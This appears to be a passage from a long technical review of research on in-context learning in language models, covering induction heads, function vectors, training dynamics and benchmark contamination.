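Learning is the better explanation when someone made up the relevant facts for the prompt or kept them private. Examples include the word endings, the "foo" and "bar" labels, the researchers' messages, and the graphs of fruit names that GPT-6.1-Terra could navigate after 32 demonstrations. In all these cases, a model that didn't use the pairing of inputs with answers in the examples would do no better than chance.

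A defender of recognition can reply that the model is recognising a more general task, such as "label new items the way these examples do". Pan and colleagues concede that matching abstract labels to concepts from pretraining might count as an advanced form of recognition. This is hard to rule out, and the model's *method* for using examples surely comes from pretraining. But a theory of recognition this broad no longer predicts that wrong labels are harmless. Experiments can still settle whether the pairing of inputs and answers matters, and for large models it does.

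Many practical prompts both teach a task and identify one the model already knows. Suppose a company wants to sort customers' emails into complaints, orders and questions, labelled A, B and C. The model can already recognise a complaint from pretraining, but it needs the examples in the prompt to link complaints with the letter A. GPT-3's unscrambling puzzles probably also do both. GPT-3 had learned the English words and much of their spelling in pretraining, but the way the puzzles distorted them was probably new.

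There is less evidence for tasks that require longer answers. Nearly all the label experiments use classification or multiple choice, where it is easy to replace a right answer with a wrong one of the same kind. It is much harder to make a random summary that still looks like a summary of the right sort of article. Min and colleagues guessed that correct answers might be unnecessary for these tasks too, but did not test it. Kossen and colleagues thought that labels might matter less in question answering, where the answer to one question is often little help in answering the next. They also pointed out that a capable model might detect that the answers in its prompt are random and start giving random answers itself.

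## What inside the model carries the task, and how does it arise in training?

The label experiments changed the prompt and recorded the answer, so they couldn't show what happens inside the model. Researchers can also record a network's internal activity, change part of it and see how the answer changes. For each token, a Transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. An attention head is a part of a layer that adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's hidden state, weighting each earlier token by how well it matches the current one.

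### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". It has appeared once in a story, and the model has just read another "D". Two heads in different layers then work together:

1. At the first "urs", a head in an earlier layer adds the information that the previous token was "D".
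2. At the second "D", a head in a later layer gives most weight to tokens that came after a "D", which here means the first "urs".
3. The later head copies that token forward, so "urs" becomes more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head, which makes [B] more probable after [A][B] … [A], whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models can't have memorised. The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the first "urs" and the second "D" have no information in common until the earlier head copies information about the first "D" to the "urs" that follows it.

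Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Over this period, a model became better at completing "The Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

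One-layer models showed neither change, but they improved when the researchers modified the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning, by this measure. For large models, the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a similar removal test on artificial sequences. After the removal, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance.

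Olsson and colleagues suggested that attention heads that match loosely, treating similar tokens as equivalent, might account for most in-context learning in large models. Exact copying can't complete a prompt like "Korea: Seoul; Japan:", because "Tokyo" isn't in it. Matching "Japan" loosely to "Korea" would produce "Seoul", which is a capital city but not Japan's.

### A vector that stands for the task

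Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for something inside the network that represents the task itself. For antonyms, they gave GPT-J many prompts containing pairs of opposites, recorded each attention head's output at the last token, and averaged each head's output over the prompts. The average should keep what the prompts have in common and reduce the effect of the particular words.

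To find out which attention heads mattered, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and kept the ten of the 448 heads with the largest effects. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on the unshuffled prompts for that task.

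They then added the vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. This prompt contained only the query, such as a single word, with no demonstrations or instruction. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | Query alone | Query with function vector |
|---|---|---|
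| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector recovers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When prompted with "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without.

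In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson reported a similar result with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They took the whole hidden state at the final arrow of a few-shot prompt and inserted it into a prompt containing only a new query and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without the insertion.

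Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the demonstrations specify different tasks. They gave LLaMA demonstrations of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, but inserted the vector for turning them into "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time, so at that point in the network the vector had largely replaced the demonstrations as the source of the task.

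The signal may take up only a small part of the hidden state. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared few-shot prompts with corrupted versions in Llama-3-8B. Copying about 70 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions from the intact prompt to the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. It is less clear how the demonstrations produce this signal. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

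A function vector for capital cities is an average over many countries, so it can hardly contain the capital of each one. The model must therefore look up the answer after the vector has specified the task. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector in late layers had little effect, presumably because too few layers remained to look up the answer.

This is roughly what task recognition would look like inside a network, with a compact signal selecting an operation that the weights already support. But the vector could also represent a rule that the model has just worked out from the prompt, and Hendel and colleagues describe the first half of the process as a learning algorithm. Their tasks were simple and had one-token answers, so a single vector may not be enough for a task such as solving a word problem.

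### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Both mechanisms had support as explanations of in-context learning, so Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). They scored every head on both behaviours, then disabled the top-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

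Removing either type of head lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But some heads scored highly on both behaviours, so removing induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

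Part of this result comes from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. They chose function-vector heads for improving few-shot answers, but chose induction heads only for their attention on repeated random tokens. They reduced this problem by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing on others. The conclusion also fits the tasks, since most of them require an answer that isn't in the prompt.

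Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used it, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Induction heads improve the prediction of a long text, for example by completing a repeated surname, but they don't help much with producing antonyms.

The two mechanisms may still be connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more useful function-vector mechanism. This can't explain every function-vector head, since some never went through a copying phase.

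### Gradient descent without changing the weights?

In another account, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a Transformer can fit a small model to the examples in its prompt while its own weights stay fixed. It does this through the equivalent of gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

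Their setting is linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, related by y = Wx, and the network has to predict the output for a new input x. Every prompt uses a different W. If the estimate of W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so the prediction for the new input is

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx)

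An attention head can compute the second formula directly. It takes the dot product of each example's input with the new input, xᵢᵀx, and uses the result as the weight on that example's output.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.3. One step of gradient descent moves W from 0 to 0.15 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Attention computes 0.15 × (2×3 + 4×6), which is also 4.5. The right answer is 6, and a second step of gradient descent would predict about 5.6.

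This shows that attention can imitate gradient descent, but training might find a different solution. The researchers therefore trained a network with a single attention layer on many such problems, and its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient descent step. Networks with more layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent, with some improvements on the plain method.

It is much more doubtful that this account extends to language models. The exact match requires attention without softmax, the operation that standard Transformers use to turn attention scores into weights that add up to one. The networks were also trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

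*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises a more specific objection, based on the order of the examples. The formulas above add up the examples' contributions, so order can't affect the answer. The paper compares giving LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations of sorting news by topic in a prompt with training it on those eight examples. Reordering the examples changed the model's predictions far more when they were in the prompt than under any of three forms of gradient descent. This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent as a description of what language models do, though some other learning method could depend on order.

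The later paper *Learning without training* (2025) argues that a prompt acts like a very simple change to the weights of a Transformer's feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Even if that is right, describing a prompt's effect as a weight change doesn't show that the change makes the model fit the demonstrations better, as gradient descent would.

### Text that rewards using the prompt

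Nobody designs pretraining text to teach in-context learning, so something about ordinary text must encourage it. In 2022, Chan and others pointed to data that is bursty and long-tailed. Bursty means that an item occurs several times close together and then not for a long time. Long-tailed means that many items are each rare. The name "Dursley" fits both descriptions because it appears often in the Harry Potter novels and rarely elsewhere, so a model reading one of them can often predict the name better from earlier pages than from what it has stored in its weights.

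In 2024, Chen and others emphasised parallel structures, which are passages in the same document that follow the same pattern. A phrasebook is an extreme case, but a news report that gives several people's names and ages also contains them. This explanation is closer to few-shot prompting, because predicting the later passage can require the pattern of the earlier one, not just its words.

Seeing such text may not teach a model a skill if the model can predict the text without it. Yang and colleagues, who designed the word-ending puzzle that separates copying from combining, continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different kinds of documents. Real passages that define a term and later use it improved performance on the puzzle no more than ordinary text did. Artificial documents that define word endings and then require the model to supply them taught it to write the missing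 combination. In a smaller model, penalising the attention heads that favoured copying reduced their attention to the misleading example, but the model still couldn't write the right answer.

### Retrieving old tasks or handling new ones

The variety of tasks in training also matters. In 2023, Raventós and others trained networks on linear regression, drawing every training prompt from a fixed pool of tasks. A network can do well on these prompts either by working out which task in the pool best fits the examples or by using a general method that also works for tasks outside the pool. They found that networks handled new tasks well only when the pool contained enough distinct tasks.

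Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, set out both solutions. The memorising solution averages the predictions of the tasks in the pool, giving task t the weight

wₜ = exp(−Σ(yᵢ − βₜᵀxᵢ)² / 2ε²)

Here βₜ corresponds to W for task t, and ε² is the variance of the output noise. The generalising solution is ridge regression, which fits the examples directly while penalising large estimates.

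With the earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right answer for an input of 3 is 6. If the pool contains only slopes of 1 and 4, and the noise variance is 1, the memorising solution puts over 99.9% of the weight on a slope of 1 and predicts about 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and predicts 5. More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 6, but the memorising solution would stay near 3.

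Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training prompts, so a network that reached that minimum would fail on new tasks.

Turnbull and Simon trained kernel methods on the same problem. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input, here a whole prompt, with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. It has no attention heads and doesn't learn internal features. As the researchers gave it more training prompts from a pool of 16 tasks, it first learned the average task, then came close to the generalising solution, and finally moved towards memorising. Its error on new tasks fell and then rose.

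They explain this by showing that the generalising solution is approximately a simpler version of the memorising one, so a learner that picks up simple patterns first will reach it before memorising. They also delayed memorisation in Transformers by changing the distribution of training tasks while keeping their number the same, so the timing of memorisation can't depend only on the number of tasks.

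The kernel result shows that in-context learning doesn't in principle require induction heads or function vectors. It is much weaker evidence about language models, which face far more varied tasks than linear regression and do seem to use such heads. In-context learning doesn't depend on text either. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the prompt reduced the errors of two commercial video generators on most tasks they tried.

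### Sudden changes during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that Olmo 3's use of the prompt did not improve smoothly during pretraining, although a language model's loss falls fairly smoothly. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. In one test, the prompt contains correctly solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 − 60". A model that continues the surface pattern gives 4, while one that does the subtraction gives 8.

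The version with 32 billion parameters got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred when all the demonstrated answers were the same number, and when the demonstrations had flipped labels. Without demonstrations, the model also switched between the tempting answer, 10 cents, and the right one, 5 cents, when asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The version with 7 billion parameters mostly answered 10 cents.

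Random noise in the tests probably doesn't explain the swings, because scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. One more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple mechanisms compete with more general ones for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which kind prevails. But a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, so the model as a whole doesn't seem to switch between two states.

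The differences can also persist after pretraining. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, then fine-tuned both on mathematics. After fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA's science questions and the later one scored 29.8%.

Yang and colleagues found a more orderly sequence in OLMo-2 7B, using their word-ending puzzle. They blocked attention to different parts of the prompt to see which affected the answer most. Early in training, the misleading nearest example had the most effect. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the form that the question asked for became more important. This change in how the model used the prompt did not show in its accuracy until much later. The model began to beat chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write the correct form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

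### Instructions without demonstrations

A zero-shot instruction contains no sample answers to copy. An induction head can still help by repeating a name from an article in the prompt, but it can't supply "Tokyo" when the prompt only asks for Japan's capital. The model has to derive a task signal from the instruction in some other way.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extracted function vectors from short written instructions. Adding these vectors to prompts that contained only a query raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors worked better in models trained further after pretraining than in base models. But the models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only seven were the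 same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more in common between instructions and demonstrations by searching for heads whose output describes the task. They translated each head's output into the closest vocabulary words. One head's output corresponded to words like "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a list of countries with their capitals. On average, 73% of such heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

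Their criterion was lenient because a head needed only one suitable word among its top ten, on at least 10% of prompts. However, when the researchers inserted outputs into a bare query, those taken from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while those from a related task did not. The two studies selected heads differently, so they can both be right. Instructions and demonstrations seem to share part of the task signal but produce it through largely different mechanisms.

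This helps explain how a few words can be enough for zero-shot transfer, because the instruction only has to activate an operation, such as finding a capital city, that pretraining has already made possible. This also suggests why wording matters so much. Yang, Li and colleagues found that the heads representing the task were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly. When this signal was weak, a stronger association could determine the answer. For example, a model asked which company made the "Bluesmobile", a car in *The Blues Brothers*, might name the film even though it could also retrieve the manufacturer, Dodge. Artificially strengthening the signal corrected some of these failures.

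Adding a task vector can't correct a failure if the model lacks the ability to do the task. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding a task vector for capitals to the smallest GPT-2 model made it name a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

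## How much of the transfer comes from having seen the test material?

If a prompt mostly activates operations that a model learned in pretraining, the model's score on a test depends on its pretraining text. That text may have included the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination is hard to avoid in a model trained on much of the web, because people post benchmarks online, discuss them and copy them into other datasets.

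A model can be exposed to test material in several ways. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3].

| What the training data contains | Example | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | The MBPP exercise and its solution | The answer, from memory |
| A rewording | Someone else's function for flattening lists, with different names and comments | The method for this exercise |
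| Another example of the task | An exercise about reversing a string, with its solution | Practice at this kind of exercise |

An exact copy of the test material in the training data can make a test score worthless. Other examples of the same kind of task are different, because zero-shot transfer depends on them. Finding such examples in the data weakens the claim that the task was new to the model, but it doesn't make the score invalid.

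### Searching for copied text

The GPT-2 paper measured what share of the eight-token runs in each test set also appeared in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For common language-modelling benchmarks, the share was between 1 and 6%, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets overlapped more with the benchmarks' own training sets (5.9% on average), so by this measure training on WebText exposed a model to no more test material than the normal practice of training on those sets.

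Overlap between the test sets and WebText, GPT-2's training data, had a small effect on scores. About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those, which added 0.5 to 1 point to its overall score. GPT-2 can't have seen the questions, because CoQA came out after WebText's cutoff date. Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. On the Winograd test, only one question appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

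GPT-3 was a harder case, since its training data included a large part of Common Crawl. A bug had left some test material in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team measured the effect afterwards. For each benchmark, they removed every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's scores on the full and cleaned versions.

The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading tests, for example, it flagged over 90% of the items because the passages were in the training data. In every case the team inspected, the questions and answers were not. The team did find some real problems:

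| Benchmark | What the team found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 132 of the questions in the training data, in a different format; score 2.6% lower on the clean version | Marked the result with an asterisk |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% of items flagged; score 3 points lower on the clean version | Marked the result with an asterisk |
| LAMBADA | Substantial real overlap; score within 0.5% on the clean version | Noted the overlap |
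| Four Wikipedia-based tests and the Children's Book Test | Almost the whole test in the training data | Reported no results |

The drop on PIQA may have occurred because the copied items were easier, not because the model had memorised them. The team suspected this because a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, showed a similar drop, but they couldn't prove it.

The same problem can affect any method that drops suspicious items, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Suppose a model can answer 90% of a test's 50 easy questions and 30% of its 50 hard ones, so its true score is 60%. If 30 of the hard questions leak and the model memorises them, it scores 81%. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 51 right answers out of 70, or 73%, which is still 13 points too high.

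They confirmed this with two models that had the same training, except that one also saw test items at known rates. Dropping the contaminated items recovered the clean score when those items were a random selection, but not when they were the hard ones. Detectors that used a model's behaviour to tell which items it had seen worked almost perfectly for items repeated at least 64 times, but barely beat guessing for items that appeared once.

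The GPT-3 team knew that their clean versions of the benchmarks might differ in difficulty from the originals. They thought it unlikely that these differences would cancel out the effect of memorisation on so many benchmarks at once, and the shifts in score were not noticeably different for smaller models. This argument is fairly convincing for exact copies of test material.

### What exact copies teach

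In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to training data. They then trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on that data. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies, then jumped at around 100.

The models had only memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero, even for models that had seen 316 copies. Scores also fell when the models picked each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. They fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and by roughly half for models with little contamination.

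Changing the numbers in a test is therefore a good way to detect this kind of memorisation. But these models were tiny and could solve almost none of the problems without the copies, so they had little skill for the copies to improve. A more capable model might learn something from a test problem that helps it solve others.

### Rewordings in Olmo 3's training data

A search for matching words misses reworded test problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in the published training data of Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

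The researchers first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the training items, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether 100 of them in each of five datasets were duplicates. The search covered all the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only 1% of the pretraining data. When checked against 190 pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini accepted few false duplicates (at most 5.5%) but missed up to 30% of one type of real duplicate, so the true numbers are probably higher than those the study reports.

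Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the researchers found exact copies of about half the test in the reinforcement learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. They found no duplicates for MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries.

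The older checks would have missed nearly all the rewordings. GPT-3's 13-word rule removes 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. All the published methods tested, combined, remove 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. GPT-3's clean scores therefore don't show whether rewordings helped it.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, though. Many beginners write code to flatten a list, so any large collection of Python code will contain it, and a model that learned it there has learned a bit of programming.

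To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. The table shows accuracy on the half left out of fine-tuning and on a related test used as a control. TrueDetective consists of detective stories and HumanEval of Python problems.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, other half | TrueDetective | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
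|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 28.3% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.3% | 27.7% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewordings | 86.0 to 87.9% | 28.3 to 29.8% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6% | 25.1 to 26.7% | 48.8% | 53.1% |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR questions it hadn't trained on, but got no better at TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model seems to have become good at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning about stories.

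The controls are too weak to establish this. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic's puzzles was a set of science questions, which nobody would expect logic puzzles to help with much. Rewordings of ZebraLogic also gave no real benefit, and one set lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points. The gain did transfer between the best-matched pair of tests, MBPP and HumanEval, where rewordings of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

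The researchers then tried a more realistic dose. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items for an MBPP exercise were duplicates, which makes 4 in every 10,000 training items. They applied this rate to MuSR by mixing four rewordings of each of 125 questions into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, the models did better on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data did. The gain was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

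For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. After five passes there was no gap. The proportion of duplicates is also realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP. Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR, but in this experiment duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. The study is good evidence that rewordings can raise scores on new questions by a lot, but it doesn't measure how much they have raised the scores that developers publish.

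### Practising the test task

A model that improves on MuSR questions it has never seen, in any wording, has benefited from practice. Spiesberger and colleagues relate their result to 2024 work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who called this "training on the test task" and argued that it confounds evaluations and claims about emergent abilities. If two models know the same amount but one has trained on thousands of multiple-choice exams, that one will probably do better on the next exam, and anyone comparing the two will conclude that it knows more.

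Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tried to measure how much of models' zero-shot and few-shot performance comes from having seen the test material. They used dates, since a model can't have trained on a dataset released after its training data was collected. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, nine from before 2021 and seven from later, and compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the most common label.

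Models beat this baseline much more often on datasets that were older than their training data. Li and Flanigan then looked only at the newer datasets, leaving out any case in which the model could produce examples of the task on request. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51 combinations of model and dataset, with or without demonstrations.

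There are several reasons to doubt the face-value reading of this result, that zero-shot and few-shot classification hardly worked except on tasks the models had been trained on. More than half of the 51 combinations involve four early models whose training data ended by 2020. Many of the models were weak in general, and the open ones averaged around the baseline even on old datasets.

The newer datasets also cover more specialised material, such as legal wills, statements from the US central bank and metaphors in headlines. Li and Flanigan checked that these datasets were no harder than the old ones for fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning on many examples teaches a model what each label means, which a short prompt may leave unclear, so the newer datasets could still be much harder for prompted models.

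A change between two versions of GPT-3 is harder to explain without contamination. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. If the newer version had only become better at following instructions, both averages should have risen. Li and Flanigan also counted how often models exactly reproduced items from Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, and found that this count correlated strongly with accuracy across models (0.88). But better models may both memorize more and write better queries, and Li and Flanigan say they can't determine how much contamination affected the scores.

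Prior exposure to the material probably explains a good part of the scores on famous benchmarks, but models can do some classification tasks without having trained on the dataset. In Kossen and colleagues' experiment with private messages, which no training set could have contained, nearly all the models did better than chance at identifying who wrote each message.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to test for contamination in models whose training data is secret. The method compares the probability a model gives a test item on its own with the probability it gives that item after another from the same dataset. The extra item usually raises the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar, but it adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence if the model was trained on the dataset. The contamination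 score is the share of test items for which the probability falls.

On models with published training data, this method separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. However, it can't tell whether a model saw the test questions themselves or only trained on similar ones. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark, other MMLU questions looked contaminated too. Most of the more than 40 recent models tested scored well below the level that the researchers treat as a warning. This suggests that heavy training on the benchmarks themselves was uncommon, but a model that had seen a few reworded test questions might easily score below that level too.

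### Translations hidden in PaLM's training data

GPT-2 learned to translate a little, even though its training text was almost entirely English. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for the source of this ability in the training text of a larger model, PaLM. They used software to label each token's language, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and searched these for pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

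Researchers found over 30 million translated pairs in PaLM's training text. Only 0.34% of the passages contained one, but there were thousands of pairs for every language and more than a million for the most common ones. To check that these were real translations, they trained an ordinary translation system on only the 3.3 million French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

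The pairs also showed that people often label translations on web pages in the language itself, such as "Français:" rather than "French:". When Briakou and colleagues used these labels in zero-shot prompts, PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%, and its translations out of English improved by about 14 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of shared character sequences. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. This fits the idea that demonstrations and well-chosen labels both cue a model to do a task it has already seen in training.

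To test whether the pairs caused the ability to translate, the researchers trained smaller models on versions of the data with different parts removed. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English, averaged over French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Training data | 1B parameters, zero-shot | 1B, five demonstrations | 8B, zero-shot | 8B, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
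| Without passages containing translated pairs | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Also without other mixed-language passages | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Removing 0.5% of the training examples more than halved the smaller model's zero-shot score but lowered the larger model's by less than 2 points. Even after the researchers removed all the text they could identify as non-English, the larger model scored 17.3 without demonstrations. These four languages share an alphabet and many words with English, and a larger model seems better able to use such weak clues and the foreign phrases that the software missed.

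This experiment changes only the training data, which makes it one of the best designs in the debate. It shows that hidden translations matter a great deal for small models. It can't show that larger models learned to translate without seeing any translations, because the search found only whole sentences. A phrasebook entry or a remark about what a French word means would have stayed in the training data. Nobody retrained PaLM itself, which has 540 billion parameters, so the effect at that size is an extrapolation.

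PaLM's training data included a large amount of translated text and covered all 44 languages. A model trained on a few million translated sentences still has to generate the translation of a new sentence rather than copy it, just as a system trained specifically to translate does.

### Models trained on old books

Researchers can train a model on text from before the test could have existed, instead of searching modern data for leaks. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. None of this text should contain computer code, so a programming test is about as new to the model as a task can be.

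They gave HumanEval's Python problems to such models of several sizes, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, but they solved some problems and improved slowly as the researchers used more computing power.

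Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model solved this by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

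Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That could be true, but with 100 attempts a model might also find the right one-character change by luck. Overall, the results show that a model can pick up a little of a completely unfamiliar notation from a prompt, but they are far from showing that it can learn to program that way.

Poor results from such a model are also hard to interpret, partly because much of the old text comes from error-filled scans. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or about 70% after some automatic cleaning. Text from before 1931 also predates computers, and little of it resembles a list of exact instructions for a machine. The model could fail for any of these reasons, or because it has a limited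 ability to learn from prompts. Testing a model trained on modern web pages with all the code removed would help to separate these explanations.

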